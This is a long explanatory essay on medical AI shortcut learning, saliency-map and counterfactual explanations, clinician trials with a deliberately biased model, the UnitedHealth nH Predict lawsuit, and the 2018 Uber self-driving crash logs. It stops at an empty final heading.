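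In a collection like this, any difference between the sources is also a difference between patients with and without COVID-19. If one source marks the patient's left side with an "L" in an unusual typeface, the typeface predicts the disease. The researchers call this worst-case confounding. Joseph Janizek told their university department, the Allen School (2021), that worst-case confounding lets a system learn to recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

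The researchers built a second collection from sources that were more alike. It combined 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals in the same region. They trained a model on each collection and tested both models on both collections.

They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

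| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

At unfamiliar hospitals, the first model's margin over guessing fell from 0.492 to 0.26, a loss of about half its predictive power. The second model lost about 60%. COVID-19 looks much the same in Valencia as anywhere else, so a model that had learned to recognise it should have kept most of its accuracy.

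The researchers checked two other possible explanations for the drop in accuracy. Their model might have been too complex and memorised details, but simpler models did no better. The two collections might also have defined a positive case differently, because X-rays in scientific papers usually show clear signs of disease, whereas many Valencia patients had only a positive laboratory test. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Nine other model designs, including three built by other groups specifically for COVID-19, showed a similar drop.

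### From heat maps to generated X-rays

The fall in accuracy showed that something was wrong but not what, so the researchers made saliency maps. They used a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on figures in scientific papers, and the edges of the image. In one positive X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the only bright area was the diaphragm. Radiologists do not normally look in these places for COVID-19.

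A saliency map can show which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part mattered. If a corner is bright on the map, the model might have relied on the position of the patient's shoulders, the darkness of the border or the way the hospital processed the image. To narrow this down, the researchers generated counterfactual images, which are versions of a real image altered to show how it would have to differ to belong to the other class.

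They used a CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks that learn to convert images between two classes. Network G turns a negative X-ray into a positive-looking one, and network F does the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the converted images from real ones, which forces G and F to make convincing changes. Training also penalises the pair if converting an image and then converting it back does not restore the original:

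L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖

Here x is a negative image, y is a positive one, E is the average over the images, and the bars denote the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. Without this penalty, G could produce any convincing picture of COVID-19, regardless of the patient's X-ray. The penalty pushes G to leave most of the image unchanged, so the parts it changes are informative.

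The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

The CycleGAN learned from the X-rays, not from the diagnostic models, so these changes show what a model could use to separate the classes, though a particular model might ignore some of them. To test whether their diagnostic models used the changes, the researchers had the models classify the converted images. The models reliably assigned the images to the new class, so the changes included most of what the models relied on.

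### Swapping the markers

The researchers confirmed their suspicion by swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and running the model again. For the negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost even, although the lungs had not changed. For the positive image, the predicted probability fell from more than 99.99% to about 99%. The model had enough other signs to reach the same diagnosis for that patient, so anyone who saw only the diagnosis would have concluded that the marker made no difference.

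Pasting anything into an image might disturb a model, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their reported p-values imply that only four of these swaps raised the negative image's score more than swapping the marker did, and that none lowered the positive image's score more.

The saliency maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which usually sit higher in the frame in the positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold but remained low. They repeated both experiments on a random sample of X-rays, with similar results.

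A hospital could run the same test on a misread X-ray, but it would need the image the model received, because a cropped copy in the patient's record might lack the marker or border that produced the diagnosis.

### Shortcuts that work at more than one hospital

Testing a model at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. The direction of the X-ray beam was a shortcut that stopped working in Valencia. In the first collection, 26% of the positive images and 40% of the negative ones were taken from front to back. In Valencia the figures were 58% and 5%, so a model that had learned the original pattern would have made errors there.

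By contrast, the patient's sex was linked to COVID-19 status in both collections, with men making up a larger share of the positive cases. When the researchers retrained the same kind of model to recognise sex from an X-ray, it reached an AUC of about 0.95 or more at unfamiliar hospitals. A COVID-19 model could therefore gain some accuracy in both collections just by giving men higher scores. The researchers did not show directly that their models did this, but if the models did, even the 0.76 in the table overstates how well the model recognised the disease.

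To remove the shortcut, the researchers cropped every image to its central 75%, which cut out most of the text, and retrained the models. Accuracy at other hospitals did not improve, probably because many other differences between the sources remained.

Better data helped more. The researchers built a third collection with positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although this collection was about a twentieth the size of the earlier Valencia collection, a model trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the first collection, compared with 0.70 before. The model's saliency maps focused more on the lungs, though they still showed some shortcuts.

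Later work supports this explanation. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each look for one kind of shortcut in a dataset. In COVIDx, a widely used collection assembled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate positive from negative cases. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither of these shortcuts, but could contain others.

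Many developers of COVID-19 models had made saliency maps and reported nothing wrong, but they typically published maps of only one to three X-rays. The developers of COVID-Net, one of the best-known models, published three. DeGrave found the same fall in accuracy with COVID-Net's design and suspects that it had also learned shortcuts.

In 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 saliency maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a more recent model that classifies several kinds of lung condition, and in 9 of them saw signs that the model had focused on artefacts. Someone who looked at three of these maps at random would have about a 75% chance of seeing no problem, so three maps can establish little. All 100 maps came from correct classifications, so all of them would have counted as successes in an accuracy figure.

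COVID-Net reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Dermatologists interpret generated images

A side marker is easy to spot once a map highlights it. Other signs, such as the colour of the light, affect the whole image, and recognising them may take medical training. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore had dermatologists interpret counterfactual images from five models that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023). Two of the models came from consumer smartphone apps.

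This time the researchers trained the image generator together with each diagnostic model, and designed it to change a feature only if the change affected that model's output. For each photograph, the generator produced one version that the model classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these images without knowing how the model had classified them. They noted which version looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words.

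All five models relied heavily on how dark the lesion was, and most treated darker pigment as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. Several also responded to the number of colours in the lesion. But the dermatologists also noticed differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, fine grooves and a pink tint. One of the apps, Scanoma, wrongly flagged a harmless lesion partly because the skin around it lacked visible grooves.

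Unlike most of these features, colour is easy to change on its own, so the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images and ran the models again. With pinker images, DeepDerm made more benign predictions and Scanoma made more malignant ones, as the counterfactuals had suggested. A model could therefore classify the same mole differently under different lighting.

The malignant versions also often had darker surrounding skin. This happened most often with a model trained only on images of light skin. The generator may have mixed up skin tone and lighting, so the study could not determine which one the model responded to. Either would be worrying, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

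Saliency maps would probably have missed most of these findings. Pigment, colour and texture occupy the same pixels, so a bright patch over a mole does not show which of them affected the model's output. Counterfactual images are limited in a different way, because people can report only the differences they notice and can name, and a model might use a pattern that no dermatologist would see.

Image generators have since improved. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) reports that eye specialists could hardly tell generated counterfactual images of the retina from real ones. Realistic images are easier to interpret, but the visible change may not be the one that altered the diagnosis. Checking this still requires a test like the colour shift.

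### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing without revealing much about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed testing maps by replacing the model's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so replacing them should change any explanation of what it does. For example, the gradient of the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation.

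Researchers randomised all the weights of image models at once, then layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a model on the same images with shuffled labels, so it could not learn any real connection between image and label.

Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. A filter that traces the outlines in a photograph would fail in the same way, since it does not use the model. Its picture of a chest X-ray might still look like a sensible explanation, because it would pick out the ribs and lung edges.

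*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test itself can mislead. If an image contains only one prominent object, maps from a trained model and a random one may both highlight it. The researchers made images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random model.

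The original finding still holds for the images Adebayo and colleagues tested, but it no longer justifies rejecting guided backpropagation for every task. An investigator should run the test on the model and the kind of image in dispute. Passing the test shows that the map depends on the model, but this is far from enough to show that the map is faithful.

Another approach is to compare the maps with radiologists' markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, evaluated seven methods this way. The maps located disease less accurately than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions, fell furthest short when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape, and did better when the model was more confident. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests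 that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* concluded that the maps might not be ready for clinical use.

These results are a good reason not to use a heat map to locate a tumour. They are weaker evidence about whether the map faithfully shows what the model relied on, because a map can differ from a radiologist's outline either because it is inaccurate or because the model relied on something outside the outline. For the COVID-19 models, a map that matched the radiologist's outline perfectly would often have misrepresented what the model relied on.

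### Could explanations protect doctors from a biased model?

The researchers who found the shortcuts had thousands of images and could rerun the models, whereas a doctor usually sees one patient, one prediction and perhaps one heat map. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the heat map helps in that situation.

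The randomised experiment involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw AI predictions for six more patients, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to also see heat maps explaining the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. That model rated pneumonia as likely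 in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

The table gives the change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

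The biased model's harm was much larger than the standard model's benefit. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, or about a fifth of it. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful benefit or a small additional harm.

To benefit from the heat map, a participant had to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and then disregard a prediction that might well be correct for an 85-year-old. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation communicates. Better training might help. The participants judged written cases, and doctors who can examine a patient or ask a colleague might catch more of the errors.

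Studies of other decisions have found similar results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed an AI's suggested prescription. The paper also cites an experiment with psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor advice.

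### What later trials found

More recent studies have mostly tested whether explanations make already helpful AI more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review published in 2026, rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

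Another of the eight studies compared explanation methods on 118 people without medical expertise. Counterfactual images did better than LIME and a saliency method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But trust is useful only if people trust the model less when it is wrong, and satisfaction ratings don't measure that.

Explanations in a specialist's own terms may make diagnoses more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Detailed dermatological explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies for moles and for melanomas, by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. The gain was modest, and disagreeing with the AI increased the dermatologists' mental effort.

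*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists who viewed 912 CT images improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they could see heat maps, and worked about 25% faster. However, they had already read the same images without the maps, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The heat maps also showed where the model had detected a possible tumour, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the model's prediction.

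In both the neurosurgeon study and the JAMA experiment, the prediction changed accuracy more than the heat map did. The dermatology trial is a good reason not to extend this finding to every kind of explanation. But its explanations accompanied a generally helpful system, so it doesn't overturn the result for biased models.

### Validation or explanation

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that medicine should prioritize thorough testing of a model's accuracy on many patients over explanations of individual cases. They pointed to an "interpretability gap". As Günther and colleagues quote them, an explanation method "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean". A doctor who sees a bright patch over a lung may assume the model detected pneumonia there, when it might have responded to a medical device or the image quality.

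Some writers argue that doctors do not need explanations if they have good evidence that a system works. *To explain or not to explain?* reviews this position and notes that explanations can make a wrong prediction harder to recognise.

Critics reply that a model can pass validation despite a dangerous mistake. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) uses the example of a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. The model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in its data only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction might send patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk. The model would still have looked accurate if tested at another hospital with the same admission policy.

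*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a similar case from intensive care, where a model treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. That sign stops being informative if the hospital changes its visiting arrangements.

The critics are right that accuracy figures can hide such faults, and the COVID-19 study supports them, since a shortcut such as sex may work at every hospital in the test. But the remedy in these examples is to examine the model across many patients before doctors use it. Doctors don't have to detect the fault from the explanation of a single case, where the JAMA experiment found little benefit. The evidence therefore supports Ghassemi and her co-authors on what to offer doctors, and their critics on how to check a model beforehand. A regulator could ask developers to test accuracy at hospitals with different equipment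 and practices, audit explanations from a large random sample, and rerun the model to confirm suspected shortcuts.

*GPT Fusion* (2026), a melanoma system that combines image models with a language model, produces written reasons for its diagnoses. Its developers had not tested whether these reasons faithfully reflect how the system reaches a diagnosis, so they regard the reasons as records for a later audit, not as grounds for a doctor to rely on the diagnosis.

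Regulators have been more hopeful about review by doctors. Malcom and Smith report that the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians could review it. The JAMA experiment casts doubt on how much protection this review provides, at least when the explanations are heat maps. Günther and colleagues instead propose explanation cards, which would shift responsibility for a sound reading from the doctor to the provider.

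## A US health insurer's care predictions challenged in court

Doctors in the JAMA experiment made the diagnosis themselves after seeing a model's prediction, but in a US lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, the two sides disagree about whether doctors made the coverage decisions. Patients allege that the company used nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, to stop paying for their care. UnitedHealth replies that the tool is a guide and that only physicians deny coverage.

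The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the family's allegations. Lokken spent a month in a nursing facility before his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later, the insurer decided he could safely go home, although his therapist's notes still described paralysed and weak muscles. His appeal failed, and he paid about $150,000 to stay in the facility for about another year, until he died.

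Lokken belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer provides the benefits under contract with the government. The insurer decides before or during a stay whether to pay, so a refusal can end treatment already under way.

### What is known about nH Predict

The tool comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date. The complaint takes this description from the news site STAT and does not explain how the tool measures similarity or how much weight it gives each characteristic.

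UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies that paragraph as a whole, without identifying which part is wrong. But UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) overlaps with the paragraph, describing estimates, based on past experience, of a patient's length of stay, likely recovery and needs at discharge.

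They also describe the staff's roles. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. According to UnitedHealth, the medical director then decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the date when they will review whether the patient still needs care.

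A judge summarized UnitedHealth's position in 2024 as a denial of any use of nH Predict, though he may have been paraphrasing a narrower denial. When the families first sued, a naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News that the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not determine coverage (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*).

### Explaining the number of days

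Suppose nH Predict estimates that a patient will need 18 days of care, and UnitedHealth stops paying on day 18. Someone could ask why the tool produced that number, whether staff had to follow it, or whether stopping payment breached the policy. Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation can help answer only the first question.

An invented example illustrates both kinds of explanation. Suppose the tool predicts 26 days of care for a man with a broken leg who lives alone and walked poorly before his fall. It would predict 22 days if he lived with family, 23 if he had walked well, and 18 if both were true. For a patient with the 18-day prediction, Shapley values attribute 4.5 days of the 8-day reduction to living with family and 3.5 to walking well. A counterfactual explanation would be that the tool would have predicted 23 days if this patient had lived alone.

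This could help a family. If the patient's wife has died but his file still lists him as living with her, the family would know which entry to correct and that it accounts for five days. But the explanation would be just as faithful whether a physician ignored the 18 days or treated them as a limit.

It also would not show whether 18 days is a sensible point to stop paying. Suppose the tool found five similar patients who had needed 11, 14, 18, 21 and 26 days of care. Their average of 18 days is a reasonable forecast, but using it as a limit would end payment for two of the five while they still needed care. If some earlier stays ended because an insurer stopped paying, the database would also understate how long patients needed care, much as Rotterdam's training data reflected whom the city had chosen to investigate.

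### What the policy promised

In its policy documents, UnitedHealth told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and did not mention AI. The lawsuit survived because of that statement. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing that the law reads into contracts.

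He dismissed the other five claims because the Medicare Act displaces state law on matters that federal Medicare standards already regulate, including how insurers decide what to cover. He would have had to apply those standards to judge whether a refusal was reasonable, but he needed only to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with its own documents to judge the contract claims.

Tunheim's reasoning oddly narrows the case to whether software or a physician made the decision. A patient might win by proving that software made it, even if it was medically sound, or lose because a physician made it, even if it was wrong. This resembles the European question of whether a decision was based solely on automated processing, but here the question comes from a sentence that the insurer wrote and could presumably rewrite for future members.

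Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal, which people must normally do before they sue. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final level, so nobody could finish. UnitedHealth denies this. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so his ruling is not evidence that they are.

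Medicare's own rule, as Tunheim summarises it, requires insurers to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Medscape reported in 2023 that new federal rules also prohibit Medicare Advantage plans from relying on an algorithm instead of the individual's circumstances, and require a physician to review any denial on medical grounds. For a nursing facility stay, the legal test is whether the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide. A predicted discharge date does not determine whether the patient meets that test, though it might be a good reason to check.

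State law offers these patients little protection. The dismissed claims included three under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes that require insurers to evaluate claims by reasonable standards. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, goes further and allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. But members of Medicare Advantage plans probably cannot rely on that law either if other courts read the Medicare Act as Tunheim did.

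### Whether staff had to follow the tool

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected (about four hours for an 18-day stay), and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. UnitedHealth denies both allegations. Senator Blumenthal (2025), who led a Senate investigation of coverage denials, raised a similar concern in a letter to the company, writing that reviewers may have come under pressure to follow machine recommendations.

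UnitedHealth's main defence is that only physicians can refuse care. This could be true even if the tool had a large influence, because a medical director sees a case only after a coordinator refers it. If coordinators had to meet a target based on the tool, they would have a reason to refer patients as soon as the predicted date arrived. Even if the physician then judged each case honestly, the tool would still affect when patients risked refusal. The physician might also defer to the prediction, as many clinicians in the JAMA experiment did with a biased model.

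Predicted discharge dates would match the dates on which cover ended to some extent even if UnitedHealth's account is true, because coordinators use the tool to schedule reviews and refusals follow reviews. A close match would therefore be weaker evidence against the company than it appears. Cases in which the patient's condition suggested a different discharge date from the tool's prediction would be more informative. An investigator would want to know how often medical directors approved care beyond the predicted date, how long they spent on each file, and what happened to coordinators whose patients stayed longer than predicted.

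On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of this kind of evidence. The table summarises her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*.

| Material the plaintiffs requested | Must UnitedHealth produce it? |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Yes |
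| The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it | No |
| Policies and training on nursing facility claims | Yes, from January 2017 |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors | Yes, from November 2017 |
| The internal AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict, and its members' names | Yes |
| Savings on post-acute care that the company expected from buying naviHealth | Yes |
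| Government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute claims | Yes |
| Internal investigations of its other AI tools | No |
| Names of staff involved in ending cover | For 300 patients |

UnitedHealth had limited its evaluation records to medical directors. Elkins extended them to coordinators, who would probably have been the first to face any pressure to follow the tool. She also rejected the company's argument that records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, were irrelevant. Those records allow a comparison of how staff worked with and without the tool.

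She found the source code and data irrelevant to a claim about broken promises. That is mostly right, since the code contains no record of what a manager told a coordinator. But without the rules and data, the plaintiffs' experts cannot compute attributions or run a rerun test. They will also struggle to check whether the tool regularly predicts too few days, unless the company's documents include that check.

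### What denial and appeal rates can show

The plaintiffs' best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that patients and their representatives get over 90% of denials reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denies the figure and adds that it appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if the figure is correct, it measures how often people won after choosing to appeal, not how accurate the tool is. The tool predicts a number of days, so its error is the gap between the predicted and the necessary stay.

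The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they cite a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. A later report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), examined requests for admission to nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed denials by naviHealth.

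Out of 100 denials at these average rates, patients would appeal 18 and win about 17. The other 82 would go untested, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of mistaken denials could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. Some reversals may reflect medical records that arrived after the first decision. Still, an insurer that reverses nearly every denial patients appeal has a serious problem with its first decisions, whatever the cause.

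These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the denials. UnitedHealth maintains that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorisation (the approval of care before it begins) since May 2023. If so, the tool played no part in the admission denials that the inspector general counted a year later. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 14% for nursing facilities. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for the first two settings, and Elkins accepted its sworn evidence on this, so the highest denial rates need another explanation.

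Lokken's dispute was about ending a stay, which the inspector general's figures do not cover. If UnitedHealth's denial rate for admissions fell sharply when coordinators stopped using the tool in May 2023, that would be evidence that the tool had influenced those decisions, though the company may have changed other things at the same time.

The same difficulty affects the Senate's figures. In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024), UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for post-acute care in 2022 at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana did so at more than 16 times its overall rate. Elkins, citing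 the report, states that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

That increase was a good reason to order disclosure. But UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth's staff, procedures and software together, so the before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from the software rather than the people using it. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) adds that the denial rate rose each year while the company was automating its processes, but this also establishes only timing, not cause. Internal instructions and staff records could connect the automation to the denials, or show that managers wanted more denials regardless of what the software predicted.

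### The case in late 2026

UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages by February 2026, before Elkins ordered it to disclose more. It then missed her 30 March deadline. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth's lawyers blamed the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years. In May, Elkins granted a further extension.

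In August the company asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The company wanted to use it against the plaintiffs' theory that members paid too much for their insurance. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier, but Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September.

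No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment, or whether the plaintiffs may represent other members in a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to request class status, and 6 December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Those dates may change, because in September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new deadlines for the remaining steps. Three patients who were suing in their own names in April 2024 have since died, and their estates have replaced them as plaintiffs.

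## The 2018 Uber test-car crash and the records an investigation needs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. A safety driver, whom Uber called the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators its logs, whereas the patients suing UnitedHealth have spent years trying to get records of what staff did with a prediction. From the logs, investigators reconstructed the system's decisions to within a fraction of a second.

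The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account of the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

### The last six seconds

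The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software gave each object a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path. Uber supplied the logs and a playback of the sensor data, and the NTSB used them to build a timeline. The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
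|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

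The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. If the software records a person 20 feet from the car's lane and, a second later, 16 feet from it, it can calculate that the person will reach the lane in four more seconds. If the label changes in between and the software drops the first position, it can't calculate the person's speed from the one position left.

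The software also used the label to predict an object's path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay still. Its predictions therefore alternated between an object standing still and one moving alongside the car, while the woman was walking across the road. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person continuously under the same label.

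### Why the car did not brake

The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³.

Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had also programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, which gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling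 at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

A rough estimate from the logged speeds suggests that the jerk limit mattered more than the delay. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car was about 73 feet from the woman. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking force from building up in time. Uber later abolished the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

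The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

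Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the speed range in which the system could help pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

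Uber also ran a simulation, using its software from September 2018. The newer version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. It differed from the old version in several ways, so the simulation can't show which change was enough to prevent the crash. Rerunning the old software with only the tracking history restored would have been a better test of that fault.

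### The safety driver, the company and the state

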